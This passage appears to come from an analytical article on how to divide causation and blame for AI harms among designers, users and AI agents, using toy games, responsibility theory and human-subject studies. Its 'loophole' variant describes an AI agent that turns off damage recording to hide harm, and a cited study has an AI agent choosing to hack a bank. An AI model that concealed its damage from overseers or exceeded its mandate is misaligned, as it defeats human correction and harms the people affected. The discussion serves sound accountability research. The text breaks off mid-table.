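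| Wrong goal | Guarded training produces a speed-only AI agent one time in ten | 0.08 | Nobody | Yes, nine times in ten |

**Side effect.** The AI agent would still prefer the shortcut if the harm were going to happen anyway, so it doesn't intend the harm. The designer and the user also have the same preferences whether or not harm occurs. The problem is the objective, because every optimal policy under the speed-only objective takes the shortcut. Training on the guarded objective would have removed the risk. A designer who knew about the 0.8 risk may still have been reckless.

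**Malicious user.** As before, skipping the check is worth 4 to this user and keeping it is worth 0. The test doesn't immediately show that this user intends the harm. If the harm were just as likely with the check as after skipping it, keeping the check would be worth 4 − 1 = 3, so the user would still skip it to gain the extra 1.

This is the same problem as Louis's two victims. The user has two reasons to skip the check, but the diagram has a variable for only one of them. Suppose the analyst adds a variable for the delay that the check causes and attaches the penalty of 1 to it. If both the harm and the delay are fixed at their values after "skip", keeping the check is worth 4, the same as skipping it. Fixing only the delay would make keeping the check worth 1, and fixing only the harm would make it worth 3. Both must be fixed to make the two choices equal, so the user intends both to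 avoid the delay and to cause the harm.

The lazy user in the original example passes the same test. Fixing the delay alone makes the two instructions equally good, so harm is not part of the smallest set. The difference in intention is real but appears only if the model separates the two reasons. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find the same dependence in the version of the trolley problem where the man's body stops the trolley. The bystander intends only to hit the man if the model has separate variables for hitting and killing him, but intends his death if one variable covers both.

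Under Ward and colleagues' definition, the malicious user intentionally causes the harm only in cases where skipping the check made the difference. If the check only catches faults, that is 0.75 of the harmful cases, the same as the user's probability of necessity.

Even so, the malice made no difference to the outcome. A user with no interest in the harm would have given the same instruction to save time, and the AI agent would have taken the same shortcut. The test's result would also be the same if the user gained 0.01 from the harm instead of 5. A user's intention can therefore justify calling a case misuse even when the harm did not depend on that intention. An investigator who stopped at the malicious user would leave in place an AI agent that is just as dangerous when a user only wants to save time.

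In the **loophole** case, the AI agent now has three options. The careful route is worth 6, a shortcut with recording left on is worth 10 − 0.8 × 30 = −14, and a shortcut with recording turned off is worth 10 − 1 = 9. The AI agent therefore turns recording off and takes the shortcut.

The AI agent has a control incentive on the record. If it took the same action but the damage were recorded as usual, it would expect 9 − 24 = −15. It has no control incentive on the harm, since it gets 9 whether or not anything breaks. The diagram alone doesn't show that this incentive is absent, because it has a path from the route through harm and the record to the agent's utility.

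The intention test gives the same result. If the record were going to stay blank anyway, the AI agent would prefer to leave recording on, because turning it off lowers its utility by 1. It therefore intends to keep the record blank. The test shows this only if the alternatives include taking the shortcut with recording on. If the careful route is the only alternative, the AI agent seems to care only about speed, because a blank record alone would not make up for the 9 units of utility it would lose by taking care.

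One can distinguish this variant from a plain side effect by imagining a record that the AI agent can't change. With such a record, the agent in this variant would take the careful route, reducing the risk to 0, while an agent whose only objective is speed would act as before.

A designer who reasonably believed that the record was complete would have expected the careful route and would score 0. If the designer should have known about the loophole and could have protected the record at a cost of 0.5, the score with S = 10 would be 0.8 × 9.5/10 = 0.76.

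**Wrong goal.** The guarded objective now penalises all damage, and the AI agent can't hide any. But one time in ten, training produces an AI agent that cares only about speed. Choosing the guarded objective instead of speed-only then reduces the risk from 0.8 to 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so a designer who chooses speed-only raises the risk by 0.72 instead of 0.8. A designer who chooses the guarded objective but gets an AI agent that cares only about speed scores 0, because choosing speed-only would have made the risk higher.

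Ward and colleagues discuss a similar result from experiments with AI agents trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers later put it directly in front of the agent, the agent carried on to the end of the level without it. Getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for the agent's behaviour, because the behaviour didn't change when the coin was almost guaranteed. Agents trained with coins in many different places did change course, and so passed the test.

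### When an incentive counts as the agent's own

Training produced the AI agent's goals in all four variants. If incentives that came from training didn't count as the agent's own, no AI system would have any of its own, and the category would be useless. But the category would be too broad if it depended on intention alone. In the loophole variant, the AI agent intends to keep the record blank, but it does so because the designer's objective rewards it for that.

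A better test is to solve the game for the objective the designer actually used in training, then compare the AI agent with the optimal policies. If every optimal policy has the incentive, the incentive comes from the objective, and any sufficiently capable system trained on that objective would tend to acquire it. If the optimal policies lack the incentive but this system has it, the incentive is the AI agent's own. Everitt and colleagues' definition suits this test because it already requires an incentive to hold under every optimal policy.

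By this test, the incentive to turn off recording comes from the objective, since no other policy earns more than 9. The wrong-goal agent's preference for the shortcut is its own, because the objective made that shortcut worth −14 and nine out of ten AI agents trained on that objective learned to take care. The remedies fit this distinction. In the loophole variant, the designer has to change the objective or protect the record, since training another AI agent on the same objective would not help. In the wrong-goal variant, the objective is fine, and the designer needs more varied training or better tests before release.

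Defining the AI agent's "own" incentives by what the designer intended would not separate the designer's faults from the agent's. The designer of the loophole wanted to penalise all damage, so by that standard the agent is pursuing something nobody asked for. The agent would also count as misaligned in the broad sense used at the start, but that sense doesn't separate the two kinds of fault either. Judging by intent would also let designers disown the consequences of a badly written objective by pointing to their good intentions.

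A stronger objection is that the wrong goal may be as predictable as the loophole. If the designer knows that one in ten AI agents will learn to care only about speed, the designer chooses to take that risk by releasing one without testing it. That seems right, but it concerns the designer's blame, and an incentive can be the AI agent's own even though someone else should have found it. Suppose a test costing 0.5 would always have caught the wrong goal. Skipping it raised the risk by 0.08, which gives the designer a blame score of 0.076 with S = 10.

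The designer's training method matters as well as the objective. *MONA* (2025) applies the path criterion to each action of an AI agent that acts in many steps. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent has a control incentive on all later states and rewards. The paper's alternative combines short-sighted optimisation with an overseer's far-sighted approval, so each action has a control incentive only on the next state, the immediate reward and the approval.

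Suppose the AI agent in the loophole variant turned off recording in one step and took the shortcut in a later one. This method would remove the later payoff as a reason for turning off recording, unless the overseer approved of turning it off. It wouldn't help if a single action did both. An analyst who asks which policies are optimal therefore has to use the objective as the training method applied it, including its time horizon.

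### Wrong goal or lack of skill?

An AI agent can also cause harm by accident, because it is bad at pursuing a good goal. Earlier, an imperfectly trained AI agent with the guarded objective took the shortcut a tenth of the time, which gave the same 0.08 risk as the wrong-goal variant. The total number of harms can't show whether one AI agent in ten always takes the shortcut or every AI agent takes it one time in ten.

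Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give a simple way to describe the difference, counting an action as intended only if the agent expected it to be at least as good as the alternatives. In a well-known example from philosophy, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, and is so agitated that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead but didn't intend to run anyone over. Likewise, a guarded AI agent that takes the shortcut by accident doesn't intend to, because it values the shortcut at −14 and could have had 6. The wrong-goal agent takes the shortcut intentionally, because the shortcut is its better option.

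Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, provide numbers for the two kinds of failure. In a *delegation game*, several people, called principals, each hand over their choices to one AI agent, and the AI agents then play against or alongside one another. *Individual alignment* measures how similar an AI agent's preferences are to its principal's. In the version used in their experiments, one lists the utility of every outcome for each of the two, shifts each list so that it averages 0, and scales it to length 1. Then

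alignment = 1 − ½ × (distance between the two lists)

Identical preferences give 1 and exactly opposite ones give 0. *Individual capability* measures how well the AI agent does by its own preferences, given what the others do:

capability = (utility achieved − worst possible) / (best possible − worst possible)

The next table applies both measures to the three options from the loophole variant, after the user has said "skip". The principal is a designer who wants fast work but would subtract 30 for any damage, recorded or not.

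| AI agent | Utility of care, open shortcut, hidden shortcut | What it does | Alignment | Capability | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares the designer's aim | 6, −14, −15 | Takes care | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Shares it but slips | 6, −14, −15 | Open shortcut one time in ten | 1 | 0.90 | 0.08 |
| Shares it but thinks shortcuts are safe | 6, −14, −15 | Open shortcut | 1 | 0.05 | 0.8 |
| Penalised only for recorded damage | 6, −14, 9 | Hidden shortcut | 0.43 | 1 | 0.8 |
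| Cares only about speed | 6, 10, 9 | Open shortcut | 0.01 | 1 | 0.8 |

The last three AI agents are equally dangerous, but for different reasons. Their alignment scores are a poor guide to how much harm to expect. The agent that hides its damage scores much higher than the one that cares only about speed, because it agrees with the designer that an open shortcut is a bad idea, although it never takes one. Sourbut and colleagues deliberately include outcomes that never occur when they measure alignment. Which outcomes occur depends partly on how capable the agents are, so counting only those would mix alignment with capability. Sourbut and colleagues also prove that each measure can take any value while the others stay the same, so we can't infer one score from another.

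Rerunning the AI agent can help distinguish a wrong goal from occasional slips. Suppose an investigator thinks the two explanations are equally likely after one shortcut. Suppose also that an agent with the wrong goal always takes the shortcut, and that slips are independent and happen in 10% of runs. If the agent takes the shortcut again, the probability of a wrong goal rises to 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91. If it takes care instead, the investigator can rule out a fixed preference for speed.

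Reruns can't distinguish a wrong goal from a persistent false belief, because an AI agent that wrongly thinks shortcuts are safe will take one every time. The investigator has to correct the belief and see whether the behaviour changes. The AI agent will switch to the careful route if it shares the designer's aim, but not if it cares only about speed. However, the C-4 example shows that a sentence meant to correct a belief can also change which goal a language model pursues. It seems safer to let the AI agent discover the danger in several ways, such as from a test result or a log file, and see whether it responds consistently.

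Sourbut and colleagues found alignment much easier to estimate than capability in randomly generated games. Measuring capability means comparing what an AI agent achieved with what it could have achieved, and an investigator may never see the better options. However, their estimates use both the principals' and the AI agents' payoffs for each observed outcome. After a real accident, the parties disagree about the AI agent's payoffs, so the result is less encouraging for real investigations.

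Harm can also occur when every AI agent is fully aligned and capable. In an example based on one from Sourbut and colleagues, two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway worth 6 to the passenger and a coast road worth 2. If both choose the same road, congestion reduces its value to each passenger by 3 on the motorway or 2 on the coast road. Each car does best to take the motorway whatever the other does, so both passengers get 3, although they would have averaged 4 if the cars had taken different roads. Sourbut and colleagues call this a failure of cooperation, and neither a faulty objective nor a malicious user caused it. They also show that small errors can add up when several AI agents interact, and in some games can lead to almost the worst possible result.

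In a delegation game, each principal has their own AI agent and doesn't act. The model therefore cannot represent a user who gives a harmful instruction, or a designer and a user who want different things from the same AI agent. It can distinguish a wrong goal from a lack of skill once the investigator has identified whose preferences the AI agent was supposed to serve, but finding misuse still requires the intention test.

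## Where the attribution has no single answer

An attribution can stay open even when the investigator knows every payoff and probability in the model and has settled every question of value. This happens when a game has several rational outcomes, because the model doesn't determine which of them the players reach. Other disagreements about blame often come from a lack of facts. In the deployment example, the user's instruction made the difference with a probability between 0.75 and 1, and someone who knows how the safety check works can narrow that range. Still others concern values, such as how far cost should excuse a party, and the ranking of the designer and the user depends on that judgment.

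### A game with three equilibria

Suppose a designer and a user can each check an AI system before it goes live. Checking lowers the checker's payoff by 2 and always finds the fault. If neither checks, harm follows and lowers each payoff by 5. Each chooses without seeing what the other does. Each cell gives the designer's payoff, then the user's.

| | User checks | User doesn't check |
|---|---|---|
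| Designer checks | −2, −2 | −2, 0 |
| Designer doesn't check | 0, −2 | −5, −5 |

The designer and the user would each rather check than suffer the harm, but each would most like the other to check. In one equilibrium only the designer checks, in another only the user does, and in the third each checks with probability 0.6. In the third, a party that doesn't check faces a 0.4 chance of harm, for an expected loss of 0.4 × 5 = 2. This equals the loss from checking, so neither can gain by changing strategy. The probability that neither checks and harm occurs is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16.

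We can find how blameworthy the designer would be for not checking by comparing the risk with and without the designer's check, while holding the user's policy fixed. The same calculation works for the user.

| Equilibrium | Designer's blame for not checking | User's blame for not checking |
|---|---|---|
| Only the designer checks | 1 | 0 |
| Only the user checks | 0 | 1 |
| Each checks with probability 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

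These figures are the same for every S if cost means lost expected utility, as it does in the game version of the formula. In the first equilibrium, the designer loses less by checking than by not checking. In the third, the designer loses 2 either way. If the analyst counts the effort of checking as a cost regardless, the designer's scores with S = 10 are 0.8, 0 and 0.32.

Hammond and colleagues define the answer to a question about a game as the set of values it takes over all rational outcomes that fit the evidence. New evidence can shrink this set. Their job market game, for example, has a third equilibrium in which half of the hard workers and none of the lazy ones go to university. An investigator who meets a worker with a degree can exclude only the equilibrium where nobody has one, so the worker's expected payoff is 3.5 or 4. If the investigator also learns that the worker's policy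 is to go to university whether lazy or hard-working, the expected payoff must be 3.5.

In the checking game, at least one party always checks in the first two equilibria, so a harm that occurred because neither checked must have come from the third. In that equilibrium, the designer and the user each have a blame score of 0.4.

That conclusion depends on the assumption that nobody ever forgets a check. Suppose the investigator starts with a probability of 0.45 for each of the first two equilibria and 0.1 for the third. Suppose also that in the first two, the party who normally checks forgets one time in twenty. Harm then has a probability of 0.45 × 0.05 = 0.0225 through each of the first two equilibria and 0.1 × 0.16 = 0.016 through the third. After harm, the third equilibrium has a probability of only 0.26. Most likely, one party normally did the check and forgot it once. The harm doesn't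 show which party that was, but records of earlier releases probably would.

Records cannot settle what would have happened in a game that nobody played. Suppose the designer could have given the user a better testing tool, which would have reduced the utility the user loses by checking to 1. The new game also has three equilibria. In two of them somebody always checks, and in the third the risk is 0.08. The designer is the one who checks more often in that third equilibrium, with probability 0.8, because a user who loses little by checking is indifferent between checking and not checking only when the designer rarely fails to check. If the parties were in the third equilibrium of the original game, the tool would have lowered the risk from 0.16 to either 0.08 or 0, so not providing it made a difference of 0.08 or 0.16. Evidence about similar teams might make one answer more plausible, but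 both are consistent with the model and the full history of this team.

### When the user knows that the designer won't check

The blame scores above hold the other party's policy fixed. Now suppose the designer commits to never checking, and the user knows this before choosing. The user would lose 2 by checking and 5 by not checking, so the user checks and there is no harm. If the designer instead commits to always checking, the user doesn't check, and again there is no harm. The designer's choice doesn't change the risk, so the designer's blame for not checking is 0.

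In the deployment example, adaptation raised the designer's blame instead of lowering it. Ignoring costs, the blame was 0 with the AI agent's policy fixed and 0.8 once the agent adapted. Training makes the AI agent act on a badly chosen objective, whereas the user in the checking game makes up for the designer's neglect. An investigator therefore can't assume that allowing for adaptation will always raise or always lower the designer's blame.

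The right score for the checking game depends on what the user knew. A designer who announced that the system was untested gave the user a reason to check. If the designer skipped the check without saying so, the user had nothing to respond to, and the scores with fixed policies apply. Even for the open designer, a score of 0 measures only blame for the harm. It doesn't reflect that the designer, by committing first, avoids a loss of 2 and shifts both that loss and the work of prevention to the user.

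### When no rational outcome fits the facts

The set of answers can also be empty. An analyst who considers only equilibria in which nobody randomises will find the first two equilibria of the checking game and miss the third. Harm is impossible in those two, so the analyst has no rational outcome that fits the observed harm and cannot say who is to blame. The analyst can fix this by allowing more kinds of behaviour, such as randomising or occasional mistakes.

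Some games have no equilibrium if players must randomise separately at each decision. Hammond and colleagues show that this can happen when a player forgets its own earlier actions or observations. An AI agent that loses its context between two decisions could be such a player. If all players remember what they saw and did, at least one equilibrium exists.

### Who counts as a player

The division of blame also depends on which parties the analyst includes as players. In the deployment example, the Shapley shares were 0.3 for the designer, 0.2 for the user and 0.3 for an AI agent that adapts to its objective. If the analyst instead treats the agent as a tool that still adapts through training but bears no blame, the designer's share rises to 0.5 and the user's to 0.3. The designer's share is the average of 0.8, the amount the designer could have lowered the risk alone, and 0.2, the amount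 after the user had kept the check. The user's share is the average of 0.6 alone and zero after the designer had chosen the guarded objective.

| Players | AI agent's policy | Designer | User | AI agent | Nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | Adapts | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Designer and user | Adapts | 0.5 | 0.3 | – | 0 |
| All three | Fixed | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Designer and user | Fixed | 0 | 0.6 | – | 0.2 |

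In the first two rows, any player could have removed 0.6 of the risk, so all of them split that part equally. Only some could have removed the other 0.2, and they split it among themselves. Adding a fourth player, such as a hosting provider that could have blocked the shortcut, would reduce the designer's share from 0.3 to 0.6/4 + 0.2/3, or about 0.22. A designer can therefore reduce its share by naming as many capable parties as possible, including its own AI agent.

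The attribution depends on whether we pass the AI agent's share to its maker or treat the agent as a tool. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, suggest that responsibility for what artificial agents do should, for now, probably pass to their owners and manufacturers. Passing on the AI agent's 0.3 gives the designer 0.6 and the user 0.2, while treating it as a tool and leaving it out of the game gives them 0.5 and 0.3. The first method makes the designer answer for everything the AI agent could have done, while the second counts only what the designer could have done through training. The second seems fairer if the designer's only power over the agent was the choice of objective.

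In the last row of the table, 0.2 of the 0.8 is attributed to nobody. The tool takes the shortcut whatever its objective is, and the best the user can do is keep the check, which leaves a risk of 0.2.

Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, would not treat this remainder as missing responsibility. They divide only the *attributable value*, the actual risk minus the lowest risk that all the players could have achieved together. In their example, two self-driving cars approach a snowy junction and are certain to crash if neither brakes. When braking, the first car fails to stop with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.6, so if both brake they still crash with probability 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. When neither brakes, Mu and Najib divide the other 0.88, giving 0.64 to the first car and 0.24 to the second,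 because the first car has better brakes and could have reduced the risk more.

That is sensible for ice on the road, which no one chose. It is less convincing for the 0.2 in the deployment example, which is unavoidable only because the analyst has fixed the policy of a system that somebody trained. Mu and Najib's method also requires knowing which policies the players used. In the checking game, it assigns each party 0.08 in the third equilibrium and nothing in the other two, so its attribution still depends on the equilibrium.

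*Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) proposes assigning any remaining responsibility to an "institutional layer" if that layer had the authority and capacity to close the gap, for example through certification, monitoring or compensation, but failed to do so. In a causal game, an institution that meets this condition is another player that could have acted differently. It would be clearer to add the certifier to the model, with its own options and costs, and recalculate everyone's share than to assign it the remainder.

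### Harms for which nobody is responsible

Philosophers call an outcome for which no individual is responsible a *responsibility void*. Braham and van Hees, in *Voids or Fragmentation*, hold a person responsible for an outcome if three conditions are met:

- The person can act intentionally and tell right from wrong.
- The person's conduct was a necessary part of some set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the outcome.
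- The person had a reasonable alternative with a lower probability of contributing to the outcome in this way.

A responsibility void occurs when nobody meets all three conditions. Braham and van Hees give the example of two friends who agree to meet but forget to say where. One goes to Grand Central Station and the other to Café Central. Both places were equally likely, so neither friend could have made a missed meeting less likely by choosing differently, and neither is responsible for it.

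The checking game has no void of this kind, since each party had an option that was certain to prevent the harm. But it can have what Braham and van Hees call an *epistemic void*, which arises from false but justified beliefs. Suppose the user's manual states that the designer checks every release, while the designer's contract with the user's employer assigns the check to the user. If each party is justifiably certain that the other will check, each thinks that skipping the check adds no risk. Neither checks, harm follows, and both have a blame score of 0 when it is calculated from their own beliefs.

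A third kind, the *normative void*, depends on what counts as a reasonable alternative. A committee may reach a decision that all its members oppose, because it votes separately on several questions and then combines the results. If the members could have prevented the decision only by voting against their honest opinions, and such voting is unacceptable, nobody is responsible. Braham and van Hees think that such tactical voting is usually acceptable, so they see no void in this case. An AI agent that could have prevented a harm only by disobeying a legitimate instruction would raise a similar question.

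Counting groups as well as individuals removes many responsibility voids. For example, the two friends could easily have met by acting together. In Baier and colleagues' account, which divides a group's responsibility among its members, a void remains only if the event was impossible whatever the players did, or if all of them together could not have ruled it out. The second case can arise with AI systems. If the AI agent is a tool with a fixed policy, the designer and the user together can't rule out harm. Under the forward and strategic versions of the account, neither is then responsible and all of the harm is left unattributed, even though the user could have cut the risk by three quarters.

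Blaming the group doesn't automatically fill an epistemic void either. Friedenberg and Halpern acknowledge that it is unclear whose beliefs to use when judging a group. In the checking game, the designer believed there was nothing to prevent, so the group's blame is also 0 if we use the designer's beliefs. Someone who had read both the manual and the contract would believe that the pair could have lowered the risk from 1 to 0. Filling the void therefore means judging the parties by knowledge that neither had, which is harsh unless comparing the two documents was part of somebody's job.

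### Fragmented responsibility

Braham and van Hees argue that avoiding voids can leave responsibility *fragmented*, meaning that the people responsible for an outcome are responsible for different features of it. In their example, a hiring committee can appoint Ben or Alice, who are social choice theorists, or Charlie, who is an econometrician. The vote is tied three ways, and the chair breaks the tie in favour of Ben. Under their three conditions, the member who voted for Alice is responsible for the appointment of a social choice theorist, but not for the appointment of a man. For the member who voted for Charlie, it is the other way round. Only the chair is responsible for every feature of the outcome.

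They prove that if a decision procedure has at least three possible outcomes and never produces voids or fragmentation, it must be a dictatorship, in which one person can force any outcome. Since dictatorship is usually undesirable or impossible, one has to accept voids or fragmentation. They choose fragmentation because voids would let culpable managers escape responsibility for corporate disasters such as the Bhopal gas leak, while a procedure without voids gives the people in it a reason to prevent the harm from happening again.

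The theorem shows only that some possible course of events produces a void or fragmentation, and such a course may be rare. It also assumes that any combination of outcomes is a feature that might matter, which Braham and van Hees admit is demanding.

Fragmentation suits many AI cases. In the deployment example, one could hold the designer responsible for an AI agent that disregards danger and the user for the missing check, without first dividing the 0.8 between them. Each party could learn from those findings what to change, but an insurer could not use them to decide how much each should pay, because that requires weighing one feature against another. Braham and van Hees recognise the need for weights, and expect people who want to avoid blame to contest them. Fragmentation also does not help in the checking game as drawn, where the only question is whether harm occurs.

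### Recent formal work on gaps

Jiang and Naumov distinguish a responsibility *gap*, where nobody is responsible, from *diffusion*, where several parties are. They count a party as responsible if it had an action that would have prevented the outcome whatever the others did. In one of their examples, two factories pollute a river and kill fish that would have survived pollution from either one alone. Each factory could have prevented the deaths by not polluting, so both are responsible and each can blame the other.

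The checking game has the same structure, with "doesn't check" in place of "pollutes". If neither party checks, both are responsible by this test, whichever equilibrium they were in. Jiang and Naumov point out that making the parties act one after another can't remove diffusion that exists when they act simultaneously. A designer who openly refuses to check therefore remains responsible if the user then fails to check, although the designer's blame score with an adapting user is 0. The results differ because the test depends on what the designer could have guaranteed, while the score depends on what the designer could expect. The score seems the better guide to blame when the designer had good reason to think that the user would check.

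A responsibility gap can disappear when agents act in sequence. In another example, a dance team must send a man and a woman in matching colours to an opening ceremony. Ann, Bob and Charles choose their costumes separately and end up in red, white and blue. None of them could have guaranteed a match, so there is a responsibility gap. If Ann chooses last and sees the others' choices, she can always match one of the men, and she alone is responsible if the team is disqualified.

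This test doesn't always work. In many American states, a prisoner escapes execution only if both the clemency board and the governor support clemency. If both refuse and the prisoner turns out to be innocent, neither is responsible by this test, because neither could have guaranteed a different result. The order in which they decide makes no difference.

The overdetermined variant of the deployment example has the same gap if the AI agent is treated as a tool. The speed-only objective and the instruction to skip the check were each enough to produce the shortcut, so neither the designer nor the user could have guaranteed safety alone. If the agent is treated as a player, there is no gap, because it could have taken the careful route. Treating the agent as a tool therefore leaves nobody responsible by this test, although many people would expect it to make the designer and user more responsible.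 The Shapley value avoids this result by dividing the blame equally between the designer and the user, who could have prevented the harm together.

Naumov and Tao (2025) prove in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* that, where everyone can see all earlier moves, the procedures without responsibility gaps are exactly the *elected dictatorships*. In an elected dictatorship, every possible course of events includes a point at which one party can guarantee either outcome. For example, a dean who can decide alone or delegate to a committee remains responsible even for the committee's decision, because the dean could have settled the matter either way. An operator who can approve or block an AI agent's every action would be in a similar position.

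The theorem covers good outcomes as well as bad ones, which is more than attributing harm requires. The checking game isn't an elected dictatorship, since either party can guarantee safety but neither can guarantee harm. It does have a gap in credit, because when no harm occurs, nobody is responsible for that by this test.

When some information is hidden, Naumov and Tao again hold a party responsible only if it knew how to prevent the outcome. Under that requirement, the class of procedures without responsibility gaps lies strictly between two versions of elected dictatorship, and the researchers don't have an exact description of it.

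Checking for gaps is hard in large systems. Jiang and Naumov use logical formulas to describe procedures in which each party acts once, in a fixed order. Deciding whether such a procedure has no gaps is complete for the complexity class Π₃, whose problems involve three alternating layers of "for every" and "there is". Ruling out diffusion takes two layers. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) considers whether one can close a gap by asking who could have prevented the gap itself, and so on up to some level d. Deciding this takes 2d + 1 layers. With three parties and a few options each, one can check the table by hand.

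Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, offer a more sweeping result. They consider loops in which humans and AI agents influence one another, and require four things of any division of responsibility:

1. Only parties that affected the outcome have a share.
2. No party's share exceeds the probability with which it could foresee the outcome.
3. At least one party has a share above some minimum.
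4. The shares add up to 1.

The more autonomous the AI agents are, the less anyone in the loop can foresee. Tibebu and Shemtaga measure an AI agent's autonomy as how often it acts outside human approval times how independent its beliefs are of its supervisor's. If the least autonomous AI agent in the loop scores 0.8, there are outcomes of the loop that no party can foresee with a probability above 0.2. In a loop of three, the shares can then add up to at most 0.6, which leaves at least 0.4 unallocated. The requirements conflict once autonomy exceeds 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of parties in the smallest such loop.

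The theorem depends mostly on the second requirement, which is hard to accept. If one person, acting alone, knowingly takes a 20% risk of injuring somebody and the injury happens, the second requirement limits that person's share to 0.2, while the fourth requires it to be 1. This conflict arises without any AI agent, so it is weak evidence that autonomy makes responsibility disappear. The theorem also assumes that the loop settles into a single equilibrium, which excludes games like the checking game. Tibebu and Shemtaga mention a legal alternative, joint and several liability, under which a court can hold each defendant liable for the whole of an indivisible harm.

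### What an investigator can still report

The fullest report lists every answer. In the checking game, the scores for the designer and the user are 1 and 0, 0 and 1, or 0.4 and 0.4. The scores need to stay in pairs because a reader given a separate range of 0 to 1 for each party could conclude that both might be fully to blame, or neither, and no equilibrium supports either conclusion.

When the set is large, bounds are easier to use. Hammond and colleagues suggest reporting the highest or lowest value, or asking whether a statement holds in at least one rational outcome or in all of them. In every equilibrium of the checking game, the risk of harm is at most 0.16, the two blame scores add up to at least 0.8, and either party alone could have prevented the harm.

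The ranking of the parties' shares can be more stable than the shares themselves. In the deployment example, the designer's share is 0.3 or 0.5, depending on whether the AI agent is a player, but it exceeds the user's in both cases. The order reverses only if the agent's policy is assumed to stay fixed, which is the wrong assumption for an objective used in training. An investigator can therefore report with some confidence that the designer has a larger share than the user, at least when costs are left out.

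Hammond and colleagues also let the analyst assign probabilities to the policies and average over them. With equal weights on the three equilibria of the checking game, the designer's score before any evidence is (1 + 0 + 0.4)/3, or about 0.47. This gives a single figure, but no equilibrium has that score and nothing justifies the equal weights. Averaging is more useful when records or similar cases support the weights.

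### Is a range any use to someone who must decide?

A judge has to order a specific payment, and an engineer has to choose a repair. Either could reasonably complain that a set of answers still leaves them to decide which one to use.

The range of answers is often narrow enough to act on. Suppose the harm in the deployment example cost $100,000, and the designer and the user must cover it in proportion to their shares. If the AI agent is a tool that adapts, the designer pays 0.5/0.8 of the loss, or $62,500. If the agent is a player whose share passes to the designer, the designer pays 0.6/0.8, or $75,000. Their disagreement about the agent's status therefore changes what each party pays by $12,500, and they may prefer to split the difference. An engineer may not need these figures, since training on the guarded objective removes the risk under either description.

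A range of scores is harder to use when it runs from 0 to 1, as the designer's does in the checking game before any evidence comes in, because nobody can set a payment from it. But picking one equilibrium and reporting its score would hide the choice from the people it affects. The decision has to rest on a rule from outside the model, such as who carries the burden of proof, and the investigator should say so. The range also shows which evidence is worth collecting. Records of who normally checked could move the designer's score from one end to the other, while a more exact estimate of the cost of a check would barely change it.

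For future cases, it is better to change the game, but making the parties answer for harm isn't enough. Mu and Najib study players who weigh their own share of responsibility along with their reward. If the designer and the user each also lost 10 times their share of responsibility, harm would in effect reduce each one's payoff by 10 instead of 5. In the third equilibrium, each would check with probability 0.8, and the risk would fall from 0.16 to 0.04, but all three equilibria would remain. If a contract instead assigned the check to the designer, with a penalty of 4 for omitting it whether or not harm follows, the designer would do best to check regardless of what the user does, and the user would do best to rely on that check. Only one equilibrium would remain, in which the designer's blame for a missing check is 1 and the user's is 0.

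## How people divide causation and blame among developer, user and AI

Friedenberg and Halpern call their definition of blameworthiness both descriptive and prescriptive. It could guide the design of self-driving cars even if nobody judges that way, but to be descriptive it has to match how people assign blame, which they planned to test with experiments. Carro and Lagnado (2026) point out in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* that legal decisions about causation often rest on common sense, so human judgement also matters in court.

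Carro and Lagnado ran five online studies with nearly 700 English speakers in the UK and the US. Each participant read one story about a hack of hundreds of accounts at a fictional bank involving an AI agent and a user. Participants rated each party from 0 to 100 for how much it caused the losses, how much blame it deserved and how well it could foresee the outcome. They also rated how likely the losses would have been without that party's contribution. The parties' ratings didn't have to add up to 100, so they resemble individual blame scores more than Shapley shares.

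### How much the AI agent decides for itself

The first study gave 50 participants a scenario in which a user, Brown, asks an AI agent to "generate money quickly" and the agent decides on its own to hack a bank. Participants blamed the agent much more than the user (78 against 45) and saw it as more of a cause (80 against 42). Their explanations referred most often to intent or foreseeability (26%), autonomy (20%) and norm violations (18%).

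The second study, with about 160 participants, varied how much the AI agent decided for itself. In one version, Brown orders it to infiltrate the bank's accounts. Another version repeats the request for money. In the third, he only mentions wanting funds for a political campaign, and the AI agent, which has come to value influence, decides to get money by hacking. Each table cell gives the average rating for the user, then for the AI agent.

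| Who decides | Causality | Blame | Foreseeability | Likelihood of the losses without this party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User orders the hack | 82 / 62 | 87 / 47 | 81 / 52 | 24 / 22 |
| User asks for money, AI agent chooses to hack | 51 / 80 | 50 / 74 | 42 / 69 | 41 / 19 |
| AI agent chooses both the goal and the hack | 48 / 78 | 49 / 73 | 41 / 69 | 48 / 29 |

Every difference between the user and the AI agent is statistically significant except the one between 24 and 22. The effect size is the average difference between the two ratings divided by the standard deviation of that difference. From the top row to the bottom, it was 0.96, 0.48 and 0.44 for blame, and 0.52, 0.69 and 0.58 for causality. The second and third rows do not differ significantly on any measure.

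Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's blame score also falls when the user asks for money instead of ordering a crime, because the user then has less reason to expect a crime. But the score would fall much further than participants' ratings did. A user who chats about a political campaign has no reason to expect a bank hack, so their score would be close to 0, yet participants gave that user 49.

The AI agent carries out the same hack in the first two rows, but participants blamed it much less when it was following orders. The score can reproduce this if disobeying the user counts as a cost. If S = 10 and ratings are proportional to scores, that cost must be about 3.6, because 47/74 ≈ (10 − 3.6)/10.

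### The same act by a human, an AI agent and a simple device

In an earlier experiment about two humans, people generally saw the one who carried out an order as the main cause. Carro and Lagnado suggest that their participants judged the AI agent differently because they thought it had less freedom to refuse. Their third study, with 160 participants, therefore swapped the roles: the AI agent gave the instruction and Brown acted on it. The next table compares the blame for each act with the corresponding rating from the second study. The effect size is the difference between the two ratings divided by the spread of ratings among participants.

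| Act | Blame if a human does it | Blame if an AI agent does it | Effect size |
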